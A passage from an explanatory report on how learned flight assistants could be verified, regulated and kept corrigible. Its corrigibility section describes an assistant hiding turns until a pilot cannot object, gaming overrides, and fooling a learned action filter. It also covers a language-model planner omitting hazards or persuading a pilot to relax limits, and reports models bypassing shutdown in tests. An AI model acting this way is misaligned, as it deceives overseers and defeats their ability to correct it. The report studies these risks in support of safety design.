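The evidence on limits has a similar gap. HAVE HOLIDAYS tested limits that users could set, but its results have not been published, so it is unclear whether the agent kept to them. None of the accounts describes a pilot raising an altitude floor while a learned agent was flying and the agent then changing its route.

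The accounts also don't describe how an F-22 pilot could cancel an order or stop the uncrewed aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot to press a switch, so doing either depends on a radio link and on what the aircraft does if the link fails. Nor do the accounts mention vetoes or preferences, the captain's other two kinds of directive. A pilot may have ordered a drone to manoeuvre, but no account describes a pilot rejecting a proposed turn and receiving an alternative, or asking for a smoother route.

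An empty cell may reflect unpublished work. The Air Force classified the outcomes of the 2023 dogfights and withheld most details of the YFQ-44A test, so it may also have unpublished results on mid-task directives. But civil designers and regulators can't rely on results they haven't seen, and an airliner's captain would need different directives from a fighter pilot's.

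## How can anyone show that a learned assistant will follow its instructions?

Engineers can't yet show that a learned assistant will follow every instruction reliably enough for an airliner. Tests can't cover enough flights, and mathematical proofs work best on small networks and narrow questions. Engineers can more easily show that a simpler component will detect when the assistant's planned route breaks an instruction.

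### What has to be shown

The claim could read:

for every permitted directive, issued at any moment and in any permitted state, the aircraft complies or the assistant promptly reports that it can't

Designers have to define each term before anyone can test the claim. Permitted states might include every descent with working engines and winds up to 60 knots. Permitted directives might include minimum heights from 5,000 to 15,000 ft. "Promptly" might mean within five seconds, during which an aircraft descending at 1,750 ft/min loses almost 150 ft. If the pilot asks for a smoother ride, compliance might mean taking a route with less predicted turbulence than the current one.

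An assistant could satisfy the claim by answering "unable" to every instruction, but it would be useless, so designers also have to limit how often it refuses instructions it could have followed. This limit can be looser because a needless refusal is usually less dangerous than an ignored instruction.

In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects manufacturers to detect inputs outside the operational design domain, the conditions a machine-learning component was designed for. It notes that this can be fairly simple when the inputs are a few numbers and much harder when they are images or language. An assistant could easily reject a minimum height of 18,000 ft if its training stopped at 15,000 ft. Detecting a familiar minimum height combined with an unfamiliar bank angle and speed would be harder.

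### How directives multiply the cases

Suppose testers describe the start of a descent with ten heights, ten speeds and ten distances from the ridge. That gives 1,000 starting states, and a controller with one fixed goal needs 1,000 test flights. If the captain can issue any of 50 directives at any of 20 moments, the number becomes

1,000 × 50 × 20 = 1,000,000

A simulator running ten descents per second would finish in about 28 hours. But that covers only one directive, and the captain in the invented descent gives four. Adding a second directive, again with 50 choices and 20 moments, raises the total to a billion flights and the time to about three years.

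Engineers can skip most of this testing for a conventional autopilot because its written rules show which inputs affect each other. In a neural network, any input may affect the response to any other. The grid of tests can also miss failures between its points, because a policy that can reach one heading may fail at a neighbouring one, as research on goal-conditioned aircraft controllers found.

### What testing can establish

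Since testers can't try every case, they can draw cases at random and estimate how often the assistant fails. If the true success rate is s and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is sⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest success rate that the results still support at 95% confidence. For 14 successes in 14 trials,

s¹⁴ = 0.05, so s ≈ 0.81

The 14 successes in the Guardrails flights would therefore support only a claim that the success rate is at least about 81%, even if the flights had been independent trials of one task. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, which is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

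That figure is an average over all the directives tested. If testers spread the 3,000 trials evenly over 50 directives, each gets 60 trials, and the results show only that the failure rate for that directive is probably below about 5%. An average can also hide a complete failure. If one instruction in 1,000 asks for a higher minimum during a steep turn, an assistant that always ignores it still complies 99.9% of the time.

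For airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is no more than about one per billion flight hours. Showing this directly would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft.

Not every ignored instruction causes a catastrophe, so the assistant itself could have a less demanding target. Suppose pilots issue two instructions per hour and one ignored instruction in 100 would lead to a catastrophe. An assistant that ignored one instruction in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe every 50,000 hours, which is 20,000 times too often. To be safe enough, it could ignore at most one in 20 million, and showing that would take about 60 million trials without a failure.

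A thousand computers, each simulating one trial per second, could run sixty million trials in about 17 hours. But the result would apply only to the simulator and to the mix of situations the testers chose. If the simulator leaves out ice on the wings, testers will learn nothing about ice by running more trials. Testers can also use a search program to look for the worst combinations of state, directive and timing. This is a better way to find faults, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the program is designed to pick unusual cases.

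The results also apply to only one version of the assistant. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. Manufacturers can retrain a learned system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA regards learning AI as a research topic, since no one can qualify every version. An assistant that retrained itself whenever the captain closed off an area would be learning AI.

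### Proving something about a network

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a range, including the values between test points. A simple method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest number that each part of the network can produce.

Take a "network" with a single unit that sets the descent rate from the height h and the captain's minimum m:

descent rate in ft/min = 2 × max(0, h − m)

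The property to prove is that the aircraft never descends faster than 300 ft/min when it is within 100 ft above the minimum. If the minimum m is fixed at 9,000 ft, the height h lies between 9,000 and 9,100 ft. Then h − m is at most 100 ft and the descent rate is at most 200 ft/min, so the property holds for every height in that range.

If the captain can choose any minimum from 9,000 to 11,000 ft, the height can be anywhere from 9,000 to 11,100 ft. If the checker treats the two ranges separately, it has to allow for a height of 11,100 ft with a minimum of 9,000 ft. It calculates a possible descent rate of 4,200 ft/min and can't prove the property, although the property is still true.

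Splitting the minimum heights into slices 50 ft wide solves the problem. Within a slice, h − m can be at most 150 ft by this calculation, so the rate is at most 300 ft/min. The proof now takes 40 checks instead of one, and a second directive that also needed 40 slices would bring the total to 1,600. A better checker would track the link between h and m and wouldn't need to split this small example, but such links become harder to track through many layers.

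Exact methods consider whether each unit is "on" (passing a positive number forward) or "off" (passing zero). A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units. Checkers can rule out most of them in groups, but some questions still take a long time to answer.

The standard aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues tested a checker called Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for it, each with five inputs and 300 units. In one test, Reluplex took about 50 hours to prove that a network would advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far enough away. Newer programs check the same networks much faster, but the networks are small and choose between only five pieces of advice.

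The designers used 45 networks because they had split two further inputs, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft would reach similar heights, into 5 × 9 combinations. They could handle directives the same way, with a separate set of 45 networks for each, but 50 directives would require training and checking 2,250 networks.

### Proving something about a whole flight

A proof about one command doesn't show that the aircraft will comply over an entire descent, because each command changes the situation for the next. To verify the closed loop, meaning the controller and the aircraft together, engineers calculate all the states the aircraft could reach:

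1. Start with a range of possible heights, speeds and positions.
2. Calculate every command the network could give in that range.
3. Use a model of the aircraft to calculate every state that could follow.
4. Repeat from the new range, checking each time that no state breaks the directive.

The calculated range has to include every state the aircraft could reach, so it usually includes some it couldn't. This excess can build up. Suppose the height is uncertain by 20 ft at the start and each one-second step widens the range by 5%. After a minute the uncertainty is about 370 ft, and the calculation becomes useless long before the end of a 20-minute descent.

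Unlike testing, however, a proof that covers every permitted state also covers every moment when the captain might speak, because the state at that moment is just another starting state. Engineers therefore don't have to check 20 timings separately. They must still show that the aircraft always stays within the permitted states, counting the network's memory and any earlier directives as part of the state.

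This kind of proof works better for limits than for goals. To prove that the aircraft stays above 9,000 ft, engineers can look for a set of states, all above that altitude, that it never leaves. To prove that it reaches a new airport, they also have to show that it keeps making progress toward the airport for perhaps 20 minutes. Both proofs apply only to a model of the aircraft.

### What regulators require

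The FAA says its existing methods don't fit machine learning because no one can trace a requirement such as "stay above the selected minimum" to particular weights in a network. With conventional systems, engineers can trace requirements for the whole aircraft to those for each system and then each piece of software. The agency says new methods may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods and testing tools. It wants to gain experience first on experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects.

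The FAA accepts that AI may have "a degree of control authority over specific flight functions" but holds the designer and maintainer accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. It wants pilots to understand that such a system is "not another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". It also rules out treating AI as part of crew resource management, although some designers of plays and working agreements described their assistants that way. The disagreement is partly about wording, since a system can offer two routes and let the captain choose without anyone calling it a colleague.

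The roadmap generally treats problems between people and automation as human-factors issues, not AI issues, unless AI adds a risk that other automation might not have. Failing to follow a directive outside the training distribution seems to be such a risk, but none of the roadmap's seven guiding principles mentions it.

Under EASA's classification, Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with them and can act automatically, and Level 3 systems have full authority. At Level 2, the user must keep "full oversight and override capability of the AI-based systems actions at any time". Either the user makes the decisions, or the system makes them "under the direction and oversight of the end user". In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) also calls for a workable human role that includes "training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery", and warns that placing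 a person in the loop isn't enough.

An assistant could ignore every directive and still meet the override requirement, as long as it gave up control when the captain pressed the button. The word "direction" in EASA's definition of Level 2 is closer to the claim that the assistant will follow instructions, but the definition doesn't specify how reliably it must do so.

Manufacturers could use an EASA method to fill the gap. It requires them to list the ways a machine-learning component can fail and use performance measurements to make a cautious estimate of how likely each failure is. They could list "does not follow a permitted directive" as one of these failures and estimate its likelihood separately for each kind of directive. EASA warns that the error estimates in its suggested calculation are averages, and acknowledges in a footnote that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety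 analysis is still difficult.

The concept paper also limits what EASA will accept at first. Aviation engineers give each software or hardware item an assurance level from A to E, with A for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. EASA will initially reject applications whose machine-learning components include items at level A or B, partly because it doesn't yet have accepted ways to meet its hardest objectives. The assistant in the invented descent would almost certainly be excluded if it could fly an airliner into the ridge with nothing to stop it.

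None of this is yet binding for learned flight controllers. EASA published its first proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

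Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the end of the year for both the standard and a separate report on human factors.

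| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | published March 2024 | left for a later issue |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | comments closed March 2026; responses still awaited in September | to be added later |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | published June 2026; comments closed in August | included |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft, due 31 December 2026 | separate gap analysis due 30 June 2027 |

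The last column matters because reinforcement learning produced most of the learned controllers that accept goals from a user. EASA (2026) says the proposed third issue also covers Level 3 systems, where the user may be remote or absent. So regulators are starting to consider aircraft with no pilot before they have a settled way to show that a learned controller follows a pilot's directions.

### Verify the policy or assure something simpler?

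One strategy is to verify the learned policy itself. This would give the strongest result, because it would cover goals and preferences as well as limits. But the proof has to cover the whole network and every directive, and engineers have to repeat at least part of it after retraining.

The other strategy is to leave the policy unproved and assure a simpler safety layer around it. Slides from the FAA (2024) list this approach, called run-time assurance, among the research that supports its roadmap. Suppose the policy would break a height limit after one directive in 1,000, and the safety layer would miss one in a million of those violations. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft breaks the limit after one directive in a billion.

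The network and its checker may not fail independently. If both rely on the same altimeter, and it reads dangerously high during one directive in 100,000, that fault alone makes violations about 10,000 times more frequent. EASA asks manufacturers to check that supposedly independent components have uncorrelated errors. It also won't let them lower the assurance level of items within a machine-learning component, so putting the checker in the same component as the network seems to have little benefit. A separate, conventional checker could follow existing rules.

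A safety layer can't choose a new destination or find a smoother route. A checker can cover more of the captain's directives if the assistant proposes a complete route before the aircraft flies it. Suppose the captain changes the destination to airport B. The checker can confirm that the route ends at B, stays above 9,000 ft until past the ridge, contains no forbidden turn and never descends more steeply than the aircraft can manage. These checks compare numbers, and engineers can test and trace them by conventional methods. If the route fails a check, the system reports that it has no acceptable route, and the autopilot keeps flying the old route or enters a holding pattern.

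This makes the compliance claim much easier to support. Whatever the network proposes, the checker and the autopilot can ensure that the aircraft either follows an acceptable route or reports a problem. Testers then have to measure how often the network fails to propose an acceptable route when one exists. If it fails once in 1,000 requests, the captain occasionally has to plan a diversion herself, which is inconvenient but not usually catastrophic. A few thousand realistic trials are enough to measure a failure rate of that size.

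The approach depends on accurate terrain data, a correct record of the pilot's directives and enough fuel to wait while she finds another route. It can also only partly check whether the assistant follows her preferences. A checker can confirm that a new route has less predicted turbulence than the old one, but not that it is the smoothest available.

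## Does a directable flight assistant have to be corrigible?

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, redirection and shutdown and does nothing to prevent them. A narrow flight controller needs only part of this. Its training must not teach it to avoid situations in which pilots intervene. Full corrigibility becomes important if designers let a general-purpose language model plan the flight.

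*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is about future systems at least as capable as people. It lists four requirements, which have rough equivalents in a cockpit.

| A corrigible system | A flight assistant |
|---|---|
| tolerates or helps attempts to change it or turn it off | accepts new directives, vetoes and disengagement |
| doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers | shows the pilot accurate routes, risks and fuel figures |
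| repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them | reports a faulty disconnect button |
| keeps itself correctable as it changes or creates other systems | passes the pilot's limits on to any program it uses |

An assistant can be corrigible without being very directable. It might always let the captain switch it off but give her no way to set a minimum altitude of 9,000 ft. It could also follow every heading and altitude she enters while showing her misleading fuel figures, which would make it directable but not corrigible.

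### Why a fixed objective can reward resistance

In this research, an agent "prefers" whichever outcome its objective scores higher. If being stopped lowers its expected score, an agent that can prevent the stop has a reason to do so, even if its designers never gave it the goal of surviving.

Suppose an assistant scores 10 for completing its planned turn and 4 if the captain overrides it, which she does 30% of the time. Its expected score is

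0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

Now suppose it could delay showing the turn until she has little time to object. The late turn is rougher and scores only 9, but she overrides it just 10% of the time:

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5

The assistant therefore scores higher by showing the turn late. Raising the score for an override to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the assistant could then gain by alarming the captain into intervening. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems can occur in a simple model where an agent acts once before a shutdown button might be pressed and once after.

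They also doubt that designers can solve this by penalising deception. An assistant penalised for showing a turn less than ten seconds ahead might show it exactly ten seconds ahead, when the captain is busy on the radio.

Researchers dispute how widely the argument applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these may outweigh any gain from staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a well-known mathematical version of the argument, partly on the grounds that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible objectives would reward.

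### Making the assistant indifferent

Utility indifference, a method proposed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the score for an override so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing one. The adjustment is

expected score without an override − expected score after an override

If the assistant shows the turn in time, this adds 6 to the 4 points for an override, so its expected score is 10 whether or not the pilot overrides it. If it shows the turn late, its expected score is 9 either way, so it no longer gains by hiding the turn.

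Soares and colleagues found two faults in this method. One is that the agent has no reason to make other systems it creates obey a shutdown command. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site wouldn't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button. *Human Control* (2023) also warns that utility indifference can produce subagents that people can't correct.

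The assistant can also gain by arranging to be stopped whenever things go badly. Suppose smooth and rough air are equally likely and score 10 and 0, so the assistant expects a score of 5. If it could make the captain override it whenever the air was rough, every flight without an override would be smooth. The expected score without an override would rise to 10, and the adjustment would award 10 for the overridden flights as well, even though the air would be no smoother than before.

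The details of the adjustment also matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that compensates the agent only for what it would expect after reaching the point where someone can stop it. The agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching that point.

### How overrides can distort training

A controller can learn to avoid overrides without planning to resist anyone. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers wanted it to go out.

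The same thing could happen to a flight assistant. Suppose a left route is worth 10 if the assistant completes it, and a right route is worth 8. During training, pilots override the left route half the time, and the flight that follows an override is worth 2.

| How training treats an override | Average value of the left route | Route the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| ignores it | 10 | left |
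| counts what happens afterwards | 6 | right |
| ends the flight with no more reward | 5 | right |
| ends the flight and deducts 5 points | 2.5 | right |

Learning to go right may be useful. If pilots intervene because the left route passes too close to a storm, and the designers forgot to include storms in the reward, the overrides supply the missing information. But the assistant could also earn the full 10 by turning left too late for pilots to object. Training would reward late turns even if the network had no information about the pilot.

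In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) distinguish two ways for an agent to avoid interventions. It can steer towards situations where people are less able to intervene, or it can choose actions that don't trigger an intervention. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. A flight controller trained with its safety filter switched on could learn to do the same, particularly if the filter is also a neural network.

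Some training methods avoid the problem. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action from the reward r and the best action available next:

r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually comes next:

r + γ × (value of the next action taken)

Sarsa learns from the next action taken, even when that action is a pilot's override, so it counts the override against the move that led to it, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if no one will interrupt it again, and that Sarsa does too if its updates use the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the pilot's.

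Their proofs for these two methods require a finite number of states and unlimited exploration. The proofs also require the agent to ignore some interruptions early in training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. One such method is Proximal Policy Optimization, which Bøhn and colleagues used to train their attitude controller. Langlois and Everitt found that methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward can learn both kinds of avoidance.

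Training a policy to ignore interventions also has a drawback, because Langlois and Everitt note that such a policy won't learn to avoid damage to itself. If ice jammed a control surface, the aircraft wouldn't follow the policy's commands, much as happens during an override.

A policy that ignores overrides is also not very directable, because it will go back to a rejected turn as soon as the captain releases the wheel. Designers therefore need to keep overrides from counting against the policy in training and give it a separate input for what the captain wants. Once engineers freeze the weights, overrides in flight can't change the policy, but the problem can return if the manufacturer retrains it on flight records.

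### The off-switch game in the cockpit

An agent could instead treat an override as evidence that its plan is bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

Suppose the assistant is considering a turn that has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the captain and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Cancelling the turn is worth 0. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected value is

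0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If it defers to a captain who always judges correctly, she approves the good turns and rejects the bad ones:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the turn is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

This equals 7 when e = 2/11, or about 18%. If the assistant estimates that she errs more often than that, it prefers to act without asking.

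The threshold depends heavily on how confident the assistant is:

| Estimated chance that the turn is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect captain | Error rate above which the assistant prefers to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An assistant that is 99% sure would stop deferring to a captain who made more than two mistakes in 100 decisions. This is dangerous because learned systems can be confident and wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. But making the assistant less confident than the evidence justifies isn't a good solution, because it then becomes less useful.

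Their example of a person who shouldn't have the final say is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. A pilot is much better qualified, but the assistant still has to estimate her error rate. When she rejects a left turn because of traffic that the assistant can't detect, her decision looks like a mistake to the assistant. If it raises its estimate of her error rate each time this happens, it will defer to her less because she knows more than it does.

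*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and says the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information in their game. If the agent could learn the same thing another way, it might gain by disabling the switch first and deciding for itself later.

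The 18% threshold shouldn't become a design rule, because the values in the example are invented and a pilot's error rate changes with her workload and what the display shows. It would be better to settle in advance who decides, and to keep the assistant from changing that rule during the flight.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes ranking an agent's objectives so that doing the task well can never outweigh deference. In order of priority, the agent should:

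1. defer to the person
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid irreversible effects
5. do its task

The weights on these objectives differ enough to preserve their order. Suppose the assistant gains 100 points for waiting and loses 100 for acting without approval, while the task is worth at most 10. If the captain made the wrong choice half the time, waiting would be worth 3.5 points on the task and acting would be worth 7. The assistant would still wait, because the 200-point difference is much larger than the 3.5 points it would gain on the task by acting.

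This removes the 18% threshold, but the result can still be bad. If the captain chose wrongly 90% of the time, waiting would be worth −0.9, and the assistant would wait anyway. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the person implies the other. His guarantee of benefit assumes that the person stops the agent whenever stopping is better. A tired captain with seconds to decide may not meet that condition.

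The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a different approach, which Thorstad says began with a theorem about agents that can influence a shutdown button. Under the theorem, an agent will reliably prevent shutdown if its preferences satisfy six assumptions and it expects to do better by staying on. Thorstad objects that a request to stop can change what the agent expects, because an urgent request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has that reason to comply.

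Thornley proposes solving this by training agents to have no preference between outcomes that differ in how long they keep running. A flight assistant trained this way would gain nothing by hiding a turn to stay engaged for 20 minutes instead of five. He and his colleagues have trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while still doing well within each.

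Thorstad argues that this indifference to running time reduces performance too much, because running for longer is often useful. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button to get more time to collect coins, but it is no more likely to press it when the extra time is worth far more. In a cockpit, the assistant might have no reason to avoid icing that would force it to disconnect. But the captain should decide how long the assistant stays engaged, so some of this indifference would be welcome.

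### How far the comparison holds

The case for applying this research to flight assistants is that the basic situation is the same. A system pursues a goal, and a person who is sometimes wrong interrupts it or changes the goal. The system may score better on its original goal if the person doesn't intervene. The training examples above require only these conditions.

However, a narrow controller has far fewer ways to resist correction. A network that takes height, speed and position as inputs and outputs a heading doesn't model the captain's beliefs and can't disable her disconnect button. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to program to shut down, and that the problem arises only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating people. For a narrow controller, a disconnect outside the network gives the captain most of what she needs.

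The off-switch game also gives shutdown a value of zero, but when a flight assistant is disengaged, someone still has to fly the aircraft. If rejecting the turn loses 3 points because the captain has to take over in rough air, the value of deferring falls to 8.7 − 13.4e, and the threshold falls from 18% to about 13%. Soares and colleagues noted a similar difficulty in their building site example, where stopping all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby. A conventional autopilot that holds heading and height after a disengagement would reduce this loss, which gives designers another reason to provide one.

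An aircraft should not obey every input. Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 out of a dive against the pilot's last command, and Guardrails holds the aircraft inside a boundary even when the pilot tries to cross it. A strict reading of corrigibility might count this as resistance, but engineers chose these limits, pilots can learn them in advance, and Auto GCAS has an off switch. An assistant that came up with its own reasons to overrule the pilot would be much harder to predict. Orseau and Armstrong likewise want an agent to be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify.

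Thorstad makes the requirement depend on circumstances, which suits aviation. A deliberate disengagement should give the captain control immediately, but an accidental bump of the control column shouldn't.

### When a language model plans the flight

A more serious problem could arise if a general-purpose language model chose the route and discussed it with the captain. Unlike a narrow controller, the model can use information about people, write persuasive explanations and call other programs, so it could influence whether she intervenes.

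If the manufacturer trains such a planner on how often captains accept its proposals, training could reward leaving a storm out of the summary, because the omission might raise the acceptance rate. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a related risk, that agents that learn their goals from people can gain by manipulating those people into removing restrictions. A planner scored on arrival times might give the captain one-sided reasons to lower her 9,000 ft minimum, and she would still have full authority but would be deciding on bad information.

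Recent tests give some reason for concern. Thorstad reviews a study in which researchers gave language models a series of problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Several of the most capable models usually bypassed the shutdown and kept working. Telling models to allow the shutdown greatly reduced this behaviour, though not equally in every model. In a follow-up, other researchers eliminated the behaviour in the models they tested by explaining exactly how to comply.

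Thorstad concludes that the results may reflect unclear instructions more than a general tendency to resist shutdown. The task was also harmless, and no one has shown that a flight planner would behave this way. But the captain needs the planner to stop when told, whatever might cause it to resist. She may well say "stop" while it still has an instruction to reach airport B, so designers have to specify which instruction takes priority and test that case. Methods for doing this are still developing, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation.

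Keeping the disconnect and the list of directives outside the planner, and checking its routes separately, would limit what the planner can do but not the information it shows the captain. Her display should therefore take weather, traffic and fuel figures directly from the aircraft's systems, so that she can decide whether to overrule the planner without relying on its summary.
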